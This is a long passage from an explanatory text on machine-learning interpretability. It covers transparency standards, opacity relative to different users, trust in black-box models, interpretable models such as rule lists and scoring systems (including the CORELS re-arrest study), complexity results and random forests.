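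Nobody trained this network, so applying the standard of algorithmic transparency means considering what training would do to a network of the same shape. Suppose both hidden units start with weights of −1 and a bias of −0.5. Their totals are negative for all four inputs, so both units output 0. Training relies on the effects of tiny changes to the weights, and here no tiny change has any effect, so the network will always output 0 and be wrong for two of the four inputs. Other starting weights can lead to the right answer. A program that grows a tree one question at a time may also get stuck, because neither switch on its own separates "on" from "off".

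Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency was the linear model, for which training provably finds the best coefficients. With the usual squared measure of error, the best linear model of the staircase light is y = 0.5 for every position of the switches. Of the three models, the linear one has the strongest guarantee about its training, but it is also the only one that can't do the task.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) ranks the standards, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton didn't, and the ranking doesn't seem to hold under his definitions. *Interpretability in ML* describes a decision tree for images of digits that is three questions deep, with each question about the brightness of one of 784 pixels. Anyone can follow the tree in seconds, but it isn't clear why those pixels matter.

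The meaning of algorithmic transparency has also changed. Lipton used the term for something deep networks lacked. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a model generates its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, the 2026 definition covers a network of any size once its owner publishes the weights.

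### The rule, the code and the run

Lipton's standards leave out the computer that runs the model. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel included it when she divided transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

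For the staircase light, the rule is "on if exactly one switch is up". Someone who knows the rule still doesn't know whether the tree or the network is at work, or perhaps a different network such as

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

which compares the switches instead of counting them.

Even someone who knows both the rule and the code can wrongly predict the result of a particular run. If a fault flips the single bit that stores the sign of the weight −2, the original network gives 2 + 2 = 4 when both switches are up. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits and corrupt the data, so experimenters use hardware that can detect and repair the flips. Unexpected data can also cause errors. If another program records "down" as 1 and "up" as 2, the network outputs 0 with both switches down, −1 with one up and −2 with both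 up. Rereading the weights won't reveal this mistake, because they are correct.

Training data can also cause problems that the code doesn't show. Google researchers once generated images that a network would classify as dumbbells, and found arms attached to many of them. They suspected the network had never received a picture of a dumbbell without somebody holding it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, because the researchers learned something about their training pictures.

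Programs that people write by hand can lack functional transparency too. Climate models combine submodels of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers add patches that have no theoretical justification but make the combined model work. With enough patches, nobody can state the algorithm that the whole model follows.

### A billion parameters

Suppose the network has a billion parameters and uses each of them once per prediction. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 32 years to work out a single prediction, which is too long under any plausible reading of "reasonable time."

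A person can use a decision tree with a billion leaves without reading all of it. If each question splits the remaining leaves evenly in two, 30 questions are enough to reach any leaf, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Lipton suggested for this reason that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. Creel objects that tracing a single path can't make a whole program transparent. In many programs, the easiest path to trace leads straight to an error message, and tracing it reveals almost nothing about the rest, just as answering 30 questions in the tree reveals only one of its billion leaves.

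The definition of decomposability doesn't limit the number of parts, but a model with a billion parts would need a billion explanations, and many single weights may not have one. Researchers have had some success explaining larger parts. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees. They could remove the trees from generated pictures of churches, without spoiling the pictures, by switching those units off. According to Lipton, networks also have the advantage that they usually work on raw inputs people recognise, whereas a linear model may need features so heavily processed to predict as well that they no longer mean much to anyone.

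Algorithmic transparency depends less on size. The error surface of a linear model has the same simple shape however many coefficients the model has. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how the training procedures for deep networks worked, or could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem. The staircase network with its bad starting weights shows that even very small networks can have this difficulty.

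In Creel's terms, the engineers of a large network may have short, readable code and a full log of each run, and lack only the rule the network has learned. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar gap. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but a scientist would still have to work out how to recognise temperature or turbulence in it.

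### Opaque to whom?

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people who deal with them. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, used the second sense. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Which elements are relevant varies with the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of its justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

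Carlos Zednik, also a philosopher, made this more specific. For him, the relevant elements are those a person can cite to explain what the system did, and they depend on the person's role. He works through a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone, and sorts people's questions with a scheme that David Marr devised for explaining vision and other cognitive processes:

| Person | Question | What the person needs to know |
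|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters the data | What does the system do? | The date of birth goes in as year, month, day |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? | An output of 0.794 means a fairly high financial risk |
| Applicant | Why does it do that? | Which personal facts contributed to the result |
| Regulator | Why does it do that? | Whether it associates a foreign birthplace with risk |
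| Developer | How does it do that? | Which internal variables lead from input to output |

A further question is where the calculation takes place. This matters to hardware engineers and sometimes to people who want to know in which country a firm processes their data. Zednik uses "why" to mean which features of the world the system's calculations track. People can often learn this from the data and the results, without looking inside the system.

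Knowing a system's answer leaves open the "how" question of which method produced it. A network that reads 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right might work out each bracket as it closes, or it might drop the brackets and keep a running total with the signs adjusted. Both methods end at −1, but just after the 3, the bracket method should be storing −1, while the running total should be 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. In a 2018 study that Zednik describes, Hupkes and colleagues trained additional networks to read such intermediate values from the hidden units, and the readings fitted the running total better than the bracket method.

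If opacity is relative in this way, the same model can be a black box to one person and not to another. In the loan system, a regulator who has compared thousands of decisions may know that a foreign birthplace raises the score, while the developer, who can read every weight, has never noticed. But the regulator's comparison doesn't show how the effect arises, which the developer needs to know to remove it without damaging the rest of the system.

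Understanding is relative but not subjective, because a false explanation can still satisfy someone. An applicant who hears that a low income caused the refusal, when the system had responded to the postcode, may be satisfied but doesn't understand the decision. Applicants also probably need more than the "why". Zednik thinks it reasonable that the law lets them ask which factors counted but not how the system represents those factors, because the data structures belong to the company. But Lipton, discussing the EU's plans for decisions that people can contest, held that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable claims and offer some way to dispute them. An applicant would struggle to dispute a claim about the postcode without evidence of how the system used it.

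### Trust without understanding

Many scientists would say that a model nobody understands is unfit for serious use, whoever is asking. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* calls interpretability crucial for trust, because it lets researchers check that a model relies on meaningful patterns and not on artefacts in the data. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. People should rely on a prediction only if they have good reason to think it is correct.
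2. To have such a reason, they must know how the model arrives at its predictions.
3. Nobody knows this about a black box.
4. So nobody should rely on the predictions of a black box.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, a paper on medical AI, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reject the second step. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that researchers may believe a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder compare this to the familiar point that people can have good reason to trust microscopes and other scientific instruments without understanding how they work.

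Tests can easily miss rare errors, as with the lending model that wrongly refused one applicant in 100,000. They also establish reliability only for cases like the ones tested.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example of the danger, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, and in the records they did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Tests on those records would have confirmed the prediction. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

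A reliabilist can answer that the tests showed the model was reliable at predicting deaths under the old treatment, and that using it to choose the treatment requires separate tests. That seems right, but the hospital still has to work out which changes in use matter. Someone who could see that the model subtracted risk for asthma would have known what to worry about, whereas someone with only a record of accurate predictions would have had to think of it unprompted.

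Creel's examples from physics illustrate both the value and the limits of checking software without understanding it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors unknown to cosmologists. The comparison worked as a reliabilist would hope, since nobody has to understand two programs to see that their answers differ, though somebody presumably had to read the code to correct it. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists were considering using deep learning to discard all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, a prospect some called "a nightmare". If such a filter discarded a kind of collision that nobody had thought to include in the tests, no later comparison could recover the data.

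Other critics accept much of the reply but say it covers too little. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) finds some of the arguments compelling but points to a gap between epistemic and normative justification. A doctor may have good reason to believe a diagnosis and still owe the patient an explanation before removing a kidney. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge two common worries, that reliabilism may not be able to replace transparency and that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust. People can have good reason to believe a prediction without knowing how the model made it, so the reply defeats the argument as written above. But it doesn't show that they may act on the prediction whatever the stakes.

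### Scientific understanding

The argument about understanding needs different premises from the argument about trust, because a scientist may trust a prediction completely and learn nothing from it about why the predicted outcome occurs.

1. To understand a phenomenon, scientists must know what produces it, or how it would change if conditions changed.
2. A model can give them this knowledge only if they can see which relationships it has captured.
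3. In a black box they can't see them.
4. So a black box can't give scientific understanding.

Creel supports the second premise with a common account of scientific explanation, which holds that explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them. Access to inputs and outputs alone isn't enough to identify these.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the obstacle to understanding is instead weak evidence linking the model to the world. Suppose a biologist relabels the staircase network's two switches as genes and its light as flowering, so that the model predicts flowers when exactly one gene is active. The biologist understands the network perfectly but has learned nothing about plants without experiments that connect those genes to flowering.

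Creel gives the example of Ray Fair's 1978 model of US presidential elections, which links a strong economy to the re-election of the party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists weren't satisfied until they could identify the processes behind it. Creel says the model remains opaque without those causal connections. Sullivan's view suggests instead that the model is clear enough but we lack evidence about voters.

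These cases show that a transparent model may give no understanding, but they don't show that an opaque one can. If biologists had excellent evidence that a huge network tracked the real causes of flowering, they would know it contained something to discover, but they might not know what. A defender of Sullivan could reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that knowing which genes matter is already some understanding. Meskhidze argues that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics. In her example, much of the understanding seems to come from the simulations.

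### Pictures of black holes

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) test these replies on a difficult case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to image black holes. The telescopes sample the incoming waves at so few points that very different images fit the same noisy data. The imaging algorithms therefore have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be, and no one can travel to the source to check the result.

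Astronomers are interested in machine learning because they have fallen behind in analyzing their data. The image they published in 2019 used data from 2017, and the one they published in 2025 used data from 2021. The array now observes for about a week a year, and a planned extension would raise that to about three months and later allow year-round observations.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can use opaque algorithms to make images of black holes, provided they trust the results only where other methods can check them independently. Where such checks exist, they see little need to make the algorithms explainable. This supports Durán and Jongsma, but the condition is strict. An algorithm that needs checking against established methods can save a great deal of time on images those methods could also have produced, but it is much less help with a source they can't handle.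 The case also can't settle the objection from Véliz and colleagues, because the algorithm is applied to a black hole rather than to a person who could be owed an explanation.

Doboszewski and Elder worry instead about opacity in the physics simulations. To interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, astronomers simulate hot plasma in a strong gravitational field, and they don't fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A machine learning model that depends on the simulations can inherit their errors, even if the model itself is well understood.

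## Decision trees, rule lists and other models called interpretable

Anyone who needs to follow how a model works, and not just check its results, can choose a model simple enough to read. Rudin argues that such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful. If a decision tree built to explain a network agrees with it on 90% of inputs, the tree is wrong about the network's output on the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which inputs those are. Rudin adds that if the two agreed on every possible input, the tree could replace the network.

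When a model serves as its own explanation, the explanation is certain to be accurate, but people may still find the model too long to follow or misread what its numbers mean.

### What people can read off each model

In a linear regression, people can read off the effect of each feature from its weight, as in the earlier rent formula.

Logistic regression adapts this to yes-or-no questions. It computes the same kind of weighted sum and turns it into a probability with the σ curve from the early neural networks. Adding b to the sum multiplies the odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", by e^b. If an input has a weight of 0.7, raising it by one unit therefore roughly doubles the odds. This doesn't add a fixed number of percentage points to the probability. For a borrower with a 10% risk of default, doubling the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 raises the risk to about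 18%, while for a borrower with a 50% risk, it raises the risk to about 67%.

In a decision tree, people can read the conditions that led to a particular prediction and see which branch the tree would have followed if a condition had turned out differently. The overall effect of one feature is harder to see, because the same feature may appear in several branches with different thresholds.

A rule list is a series of if–then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. The order matters to the reader because the third rule, for example, applies only to people whom the first two missed. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites Ronald Rivest's 1987 result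 that rule lists can represent more functions than decision trees of the same size, where size means the depth of the tree or the number of conditions in the list's longest rule.

A scoring system, like the medical ones described earlier, can also come from machine learning. Rudin gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. A person aged 18 to 24 at release gets one point, and a person aged 40 or over loses one. The other three lines give points for prior arrests. The total converts to a risk:

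| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has a score of 1 and a risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old, also with no prior arrests, has a score of −1 and a risk of 11.9%. The risks are the values of σ(score − 1), so this is a logistic regression in which each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Users can look up the risk in the table without computing the exponential function.

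A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

People can read an additive model as one graph for each feature. A graph for distance might show the predicted rent falling by 30 per kilometre for the first five kilometres and then levelling off, which no single weight could express. However, each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so an additive model can't represent the staircase light from the previous section. If raising either switch alone takes the output from 0 to 1, raising both must take it to 2, but the light is off when both are up. Some additive models therefore include extra terms for chosen pairs of features.

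### The cost of an extra rule

None of these forms is short by nature, since a tree can have thousands of leaves and a linear model thousands of weights. Rudin therefore includes length in the quantity that training minimises:

(share of training examples the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

Size is the number of leaves in a tree, rules in a list or nonzero weights in a scoring system. The parameter λ (lambda) is the accuracy the analyst would give up to make the model one unit smaller. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A tree with 5 leaves and 20% error scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and a tree with 12 leaves and 15% error scores 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. The smaller tree has the lower score, so training selects it even though it makes more mistakes.

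Finding the model with the lowest total is hard. Most tree-growing programs choose the best question at each step and never revise the earlier ones. Rudin says they may produce a tree with 200 conditions when 5 would have given the same accuracy.

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program by Angelino and colleagues, finds the best rule list and proves that it is the best. In their main study of re-arrest, it chose from about 122 possible conditions, which can form some 2.9 trillion ordered lists of six rules. CORELS avoids examining most of them by building lists from the top. Once a rule has applied to a person, no later rule can change that person's prediction, so any errors up to that point are final. Suppose λ is 0.01, the best complete list so far scores 0.30, and CORELS is considering four opening rules that already misclassify 27% of all the examples. Any list that begins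 with these rules must score at least 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.31, so CORELS can discard them all at once. When every list has been either examined or discarded, CORELS has proved that no other list built from these conditions scores better on the training data. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute for the re-arrest data.

### Three rules about re-arrest

The data came from Broward County, Florida, and covered people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. This is one of the lists CORELS found:

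```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male            then predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and priors are 2–3    then predict arrest
else if priors are more than 3             then predict arrest
else                                       predict no arrest
```

"Priors" are previous offences, and the list predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next two years. For a 22-year-old woman with two priors, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the list predicts arrest. If she were 24 with the same record, no rule would apply and the list would predict no arrest.

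A careful reader can also notice that the list oddly predicts no arrest for a woman of 19 with three priors, but predicts arrest for a woman of 21 with the same record. The younger woman doesn't meet the first rule because she isn't male, the second because she is too young, or the third because she has too few priors. There may have been too few very young women with long records to justify adding another rule, or the difference may be real. Either way, a defence lawyer could raise the question after a minute with the list, while nobody outside the company could look for a similar oddity in COMPAS.

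To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts, learned a list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 32 of the about 6,200 training records. The resulting lists resembled the one above, with slightly different age bands and sometimes a fourth rule. On average they were right for 66.5% of the test records, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the ten tests. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of arrest.

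The half-point difference is well within that variation. Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody in the data would face a new charge within two years would have been right 54% of the time. CORELS also learned from records of the same county, an advantage that COMPAS, which is used across the country, may not have had. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that a court needs a secret formula with more than 130 inputs to predict this well. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and priors, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten rounds, again with accuracy comparable to COMPAS. They report that Dressel and Farid later got a similar result from a logistic regression on those two features.

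COMPAS wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and so did the CORELS lists. The lists do not use race, and no optimal list included it even when the program could choose conditions about race. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants, so rules about age and record affected them more. Angelino and colleagues say that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can see the model, but they don't conclude that their own lists are fair.

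### Odd or even

A penalty on size helps only if a short model exists. Suppose a model receives ten yes-or-no inputs and has to tell whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A decision tree for this task needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, because every path must check all ten inputs. If a path skipped one, changing that input would change the right answer but not the leaf, so one of the two predictions would be wrong.

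For a network of the kind that controlled the staircase light, ten hidden units are enough. Write s for the number of inputs that are "yes". Each hidden unit adds up the inputs and subtracts a different constant:

h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1), …, h₁₀ = max(0, s − 9)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ + … − 2h₁₀

When three inputs are "yes", the first three units output 3, 2 and 1 and the rest output 0, so y = 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. When four are "yes", y = 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Each additional "yes" switches the output between 0 and 1.

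Someone who has seen this can describe the network in a sentence, but would probably struggle to discover the same rule by reading the tree's 1,024 leaves. However, a person designed this network, and training could produce one with the same outputs but weights that are much harder to read. A single prediction is still easier to follow in the tree, because its user answers only ten questions. But the example shows that a model family's reputation is a poor guide to whether people will understand a particular model.

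### Conditions that make no difference

Every condition on a path through the odd-or-even tree affects the answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found that this is unusual. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of three smoke detectors detects smoke. A tree checks them one after another:

```
Smoke at detector 1?
├─ yes: alarm
└─ no:  smoke at detector 2?
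        ├─ yes: alarm
        └─ no:  smoke at detector 3?
                ├─ yes: alarm
                └─ no:  no alarm
```

If only the third detector finds smoke, the path is "no smoke at 1, no smoke at 2, smoke at 3", although the third condition alone is enough for the alarm. Changing the order of the questions only moves the redundant conditions to another detector's path. With a hundred detectors, one path would contain a hundred conditions, 99 of them unnecessary, and no learning program could avoid this while getting every case right.

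Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in example trees from textbooks and surveys, and in trees learned from public datasets. In published trees from programs designed to find the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths also had redundant conditions. One path tested five features when two were enough to determine the prediction. On some larger datasets, the unnecessary features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

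A computer can quickly remove the redundant conditions from a path. It drops each condition in turn and puts it back only if the remaining conditions no longer rule out every leaf with a different prediction. For the third detector, this leaves "smoke at 3". The result is exact, unlike Trepan's imitation of a network. But a separate program still produces this explanation after training, and interpretable models were supposed to make such explanations unnecessary.

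Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people shouldn't call decision trees interpretable. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a path with redundant conditions still accurately records how the tree reached its prediction. The redundancy matters when someone uses the path to decide what to do. For example, a doctor who reads six symptoms on a path may investigate all of them when only two affected the diagnosis.

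The CORELS list largely avoids this problem. All three of its rules predict arrest, so any rule that applies is enough to determine the prediction, regardless of the rules above it.

### Weights and features that mislead

A linear model is hard to understand if its features are. Analysts sometimes compress fifty measurements into a few new features, each a weighted mixture of all fifty, and fit the model to those. A weight of 40 on the first mixture means that the prediction rises by 40 when the mixture rises by one, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the mixture represents. Images pose a similar problem, as the three-question tree for digits showed. Rudin agrees that limiting a model to a few pixels makes no sense, because a single pixel has no meaning.

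Even familiar features can mislead if they are correlated. Suppose that in the rent data every room is exactly 20 square metres, and leave out the distance from the centre. These three formulas then give the same rent for every flat in the data:

rent = 300 + 12 × area

rent = 300 + 240 × rooms

rent = 300 + 20 × area − 160 × rooms

Someone reading the third formula might conclude that tenants dislike rooms. The weight of −160 correctly describes how that formula works, but the data give no reason to prefer that formula to the other two. The formulas disagree only about flats that break the pattern. For a 60-square-metre flat with two rooms, they predict 1,020, 780 and 1,180.

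Critics often say decision trees are unstable, because a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Rudin points out that the same can happen to linear models with highly correlated features. She considers this an advantage, since an expert who has several equally accurate models can pick the one that makes the most sense. That is reasonable when the only aim is prediction, but the chosen model's weights then partly reflect the expert's expectations, so they are weak evidence that those expectations are right.

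### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tried to compare the interpretability of families of models by how much work a computer must do to answer certain questions about their predictions, rather than by people's impressions. They counted a family as more interpretable if answering the questions took less work.

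Suppose a lender's model gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for owning a car, and grants the loan at 7 points or more. An applicant with all four has 11 points. The four questions are:

- **Minimum change:** how few features would have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is one, because losing the job leaves 6 points.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** do the job and the savings guarantee the loan, whatever the other features are? They do, with 8 points.
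- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the loan? It has two members, since no single feature is worth 7 points.
- **Counting completions:** if all we know is that someone has a steady job, how many of the eight combinations of the other features lead to a loan? The answer is six, namely those worth at least 2 points.

Barceló and colleagues studied these questions for three families of models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: linear classifiers, which work like the lender's model; multilayer networks, which use the function max(0, z); and free binary decision diagrams. The diagrams include decision trees but also let separate branches rejoin, as long as no path contains two questions about the same feature. Rejoining branches can make a diagram much smaller than a tree. In the odd-or-even problem, a diagram needs 19 questions and a tree needs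 1,023, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
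| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In polynomial time, the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is usually manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take impossibly long on large models. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but it is hard to show that none exists. For example, one applicant with a job and savings whom the network refuses would disprove the claim that a job and savings are sufficient for approval. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because they would remain difficult even if a computer could solve every NP problem instantly. Computer scientists widely believe that #P-complete problems, which ask for the number of solutions, are the hardest of these. Nobody has proved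 that any of these classes is harder than polynomial time, so this ranking depends on standard but unproven assumptions.

The usual ranking holds between decision diagrams and networks, because diagrams are easier on all four questions. Linear classifiers are easier than networks on three, but counting is #P-complete for both. Neither diagrams nor linear classifiers are easier than the other on every question. In a linear classifier, a computer can find the minimum sufficient reason by taking features in order of importance until they guarantee the result. No similarly fast method is known for trees. A computer can quickly check whether one set of features is sufficient, but there are more than two million ways to choose 5 features out of 50. The quick method of Izza and colleagues only finds a set from which no feature can be removed, and a different set may be smaller.

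The table simplifies some of the differences between models. Counting completions for a linear classifier is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, so all four questions should be easy to answer for a typical scoring system. For other linear classifiers, a computer can still approximate the count efficiently, which is not possible for networks under the usual assumptions.

The classes in the table don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a more detailed theory, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a further unproven assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) has since applied computational complexity to additive models.

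These results measure work relative to the size of the model, which favours families that need large models. A tree needs about 10¹⁵ leaves to solve the odd-or-even problem with 50 inputs, so a method whose work grows in proportion to the number of leaves is impractical. A network needs at most 50 hidden units for the same problem. The results also describe the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people, and a computer may quickly produce an answer that nobody understands.

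### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Experiments can show whether people make better decisions when they can read a model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear regression.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions were identical for all the ordinary ones, so any difference between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each,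 they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions, so it was easier to simulate, in Lipton's terms. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden model with eight features. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction, because it was more accurate than they were.

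The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the models' mistakes. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. One apartment, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two groups moved away from its predicted price by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights ended up further from the actual price.

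A second experiment with 750 new participants used prices closer to the US average and gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing what the model would predict. They did worse than people who saw no weights, which suggests that the extra numbers distracted them.

The other two experiments support that explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model. Those who then saw its weights corrected its errors better than participants in the earlier experiments had, perhaps because they had already noticed the strange layout. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

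These experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. They can't show how people would cope with a neural network, because the hidden model was also a linear regression. The participants weren't experts looking for faults, and a data scientist who read the weight for bathrooms might well have asked what happens when there are three bathrooms and one bedroom.

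### Interpretability by constraint

Rudin would accept much of this, since she doesn't claim that every tree or linear model is interpretable regardless of its size and features. She thinks interpretability depends on the domain, so no single definition fits every purpose. In an interpretable model, the analyst has usually constrained the form so that the model is useful to someone or obeys something already known about the subject. For tables of meaningful features, the constraint is often a limit on the model's size, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

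An analyst who knows that an extra room never lowers the rent can also constrain the model to respect this, which rules out the formula with the weight of −160. A long model can be acceptable if each person needs only a small part of it. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred combinations of conditions, such as a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only one combination that applied. An approved applicant would have to check all of them to understand why, but Rudin assumes that a lender doesn't have to justify approvals.

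To apply these constraints, someone has to decide what interpretability means for the task, and finding the best constrained model is usually harder than ordinary training. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before he used RiskSLIM.

For photographs, where a short list of pixels would be useless, Rudin describes a neural network that Chen, Li and colleagues constrained to compare parts of images. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training images, such as the head or feathers of a particular species of bird. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how similar its parts are to these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. A user can see that the network labelled a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those in training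 images of that species. The comparison is part of the calculation, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. However, the prototypes are in a layer at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network, and the earlier layers determine what counts as similar, so the user can't see why the network found two parts alike.

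## Tree ensembles, kernel machines and other black boxes that are not neural networks

Researchers also use the term "black box" for many models that are not neural networks. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* lists four kinds of black box that people had tried to explain by 2018: neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles and support vector machines. It classes only decision trees, rules and linear models as interpretable.

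*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists the same black boxes but adds nearest neighbours, Bayesian models and generalized additive models to the interpretable methods. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists much the same interpretable methods. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) still gives random forests and support vector machines as examples of black boxes, although it warns that the boundary is often blurred. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) includes among its interpretable methods one that adds up hundreds of small trees and another that uses a neural network to draw the curves of an additive model. The older lists classify models by family, so they would probably count both as black boxes.

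### Random forests

A random forest is a set of decision trees, each grown in a slightly different way. When predicting a number, such as a rent, the forest averages the trees' predictions, and when predicting a class, it usually chooses the one predicted by the most trees.

The method exploits the instability of single trees. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. If many different trees are about equally good, averaging them cancels some of their separate mistakes.

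To make the trees differ, the program trains each one on examples drawn at random from the original data, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. At each branch, the program also picks the best question about only a few randomly chosen features, perhaps 4 out of 20.

A formula for the average shows why the random choice of features matters. Suppose each tree's predicted rent has a random error with a standard deviation of 100, and the errors of any two trees have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the average of B trees is

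ρ × 100² + (1 − ρ) × 100² / B

With 500 trees and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 71, and adding more trees would barely reduce it. With a correlation of 0.2, it is about 45. Restricting the features lowers the correlation, because the trees can't all begin with the same strong feature.

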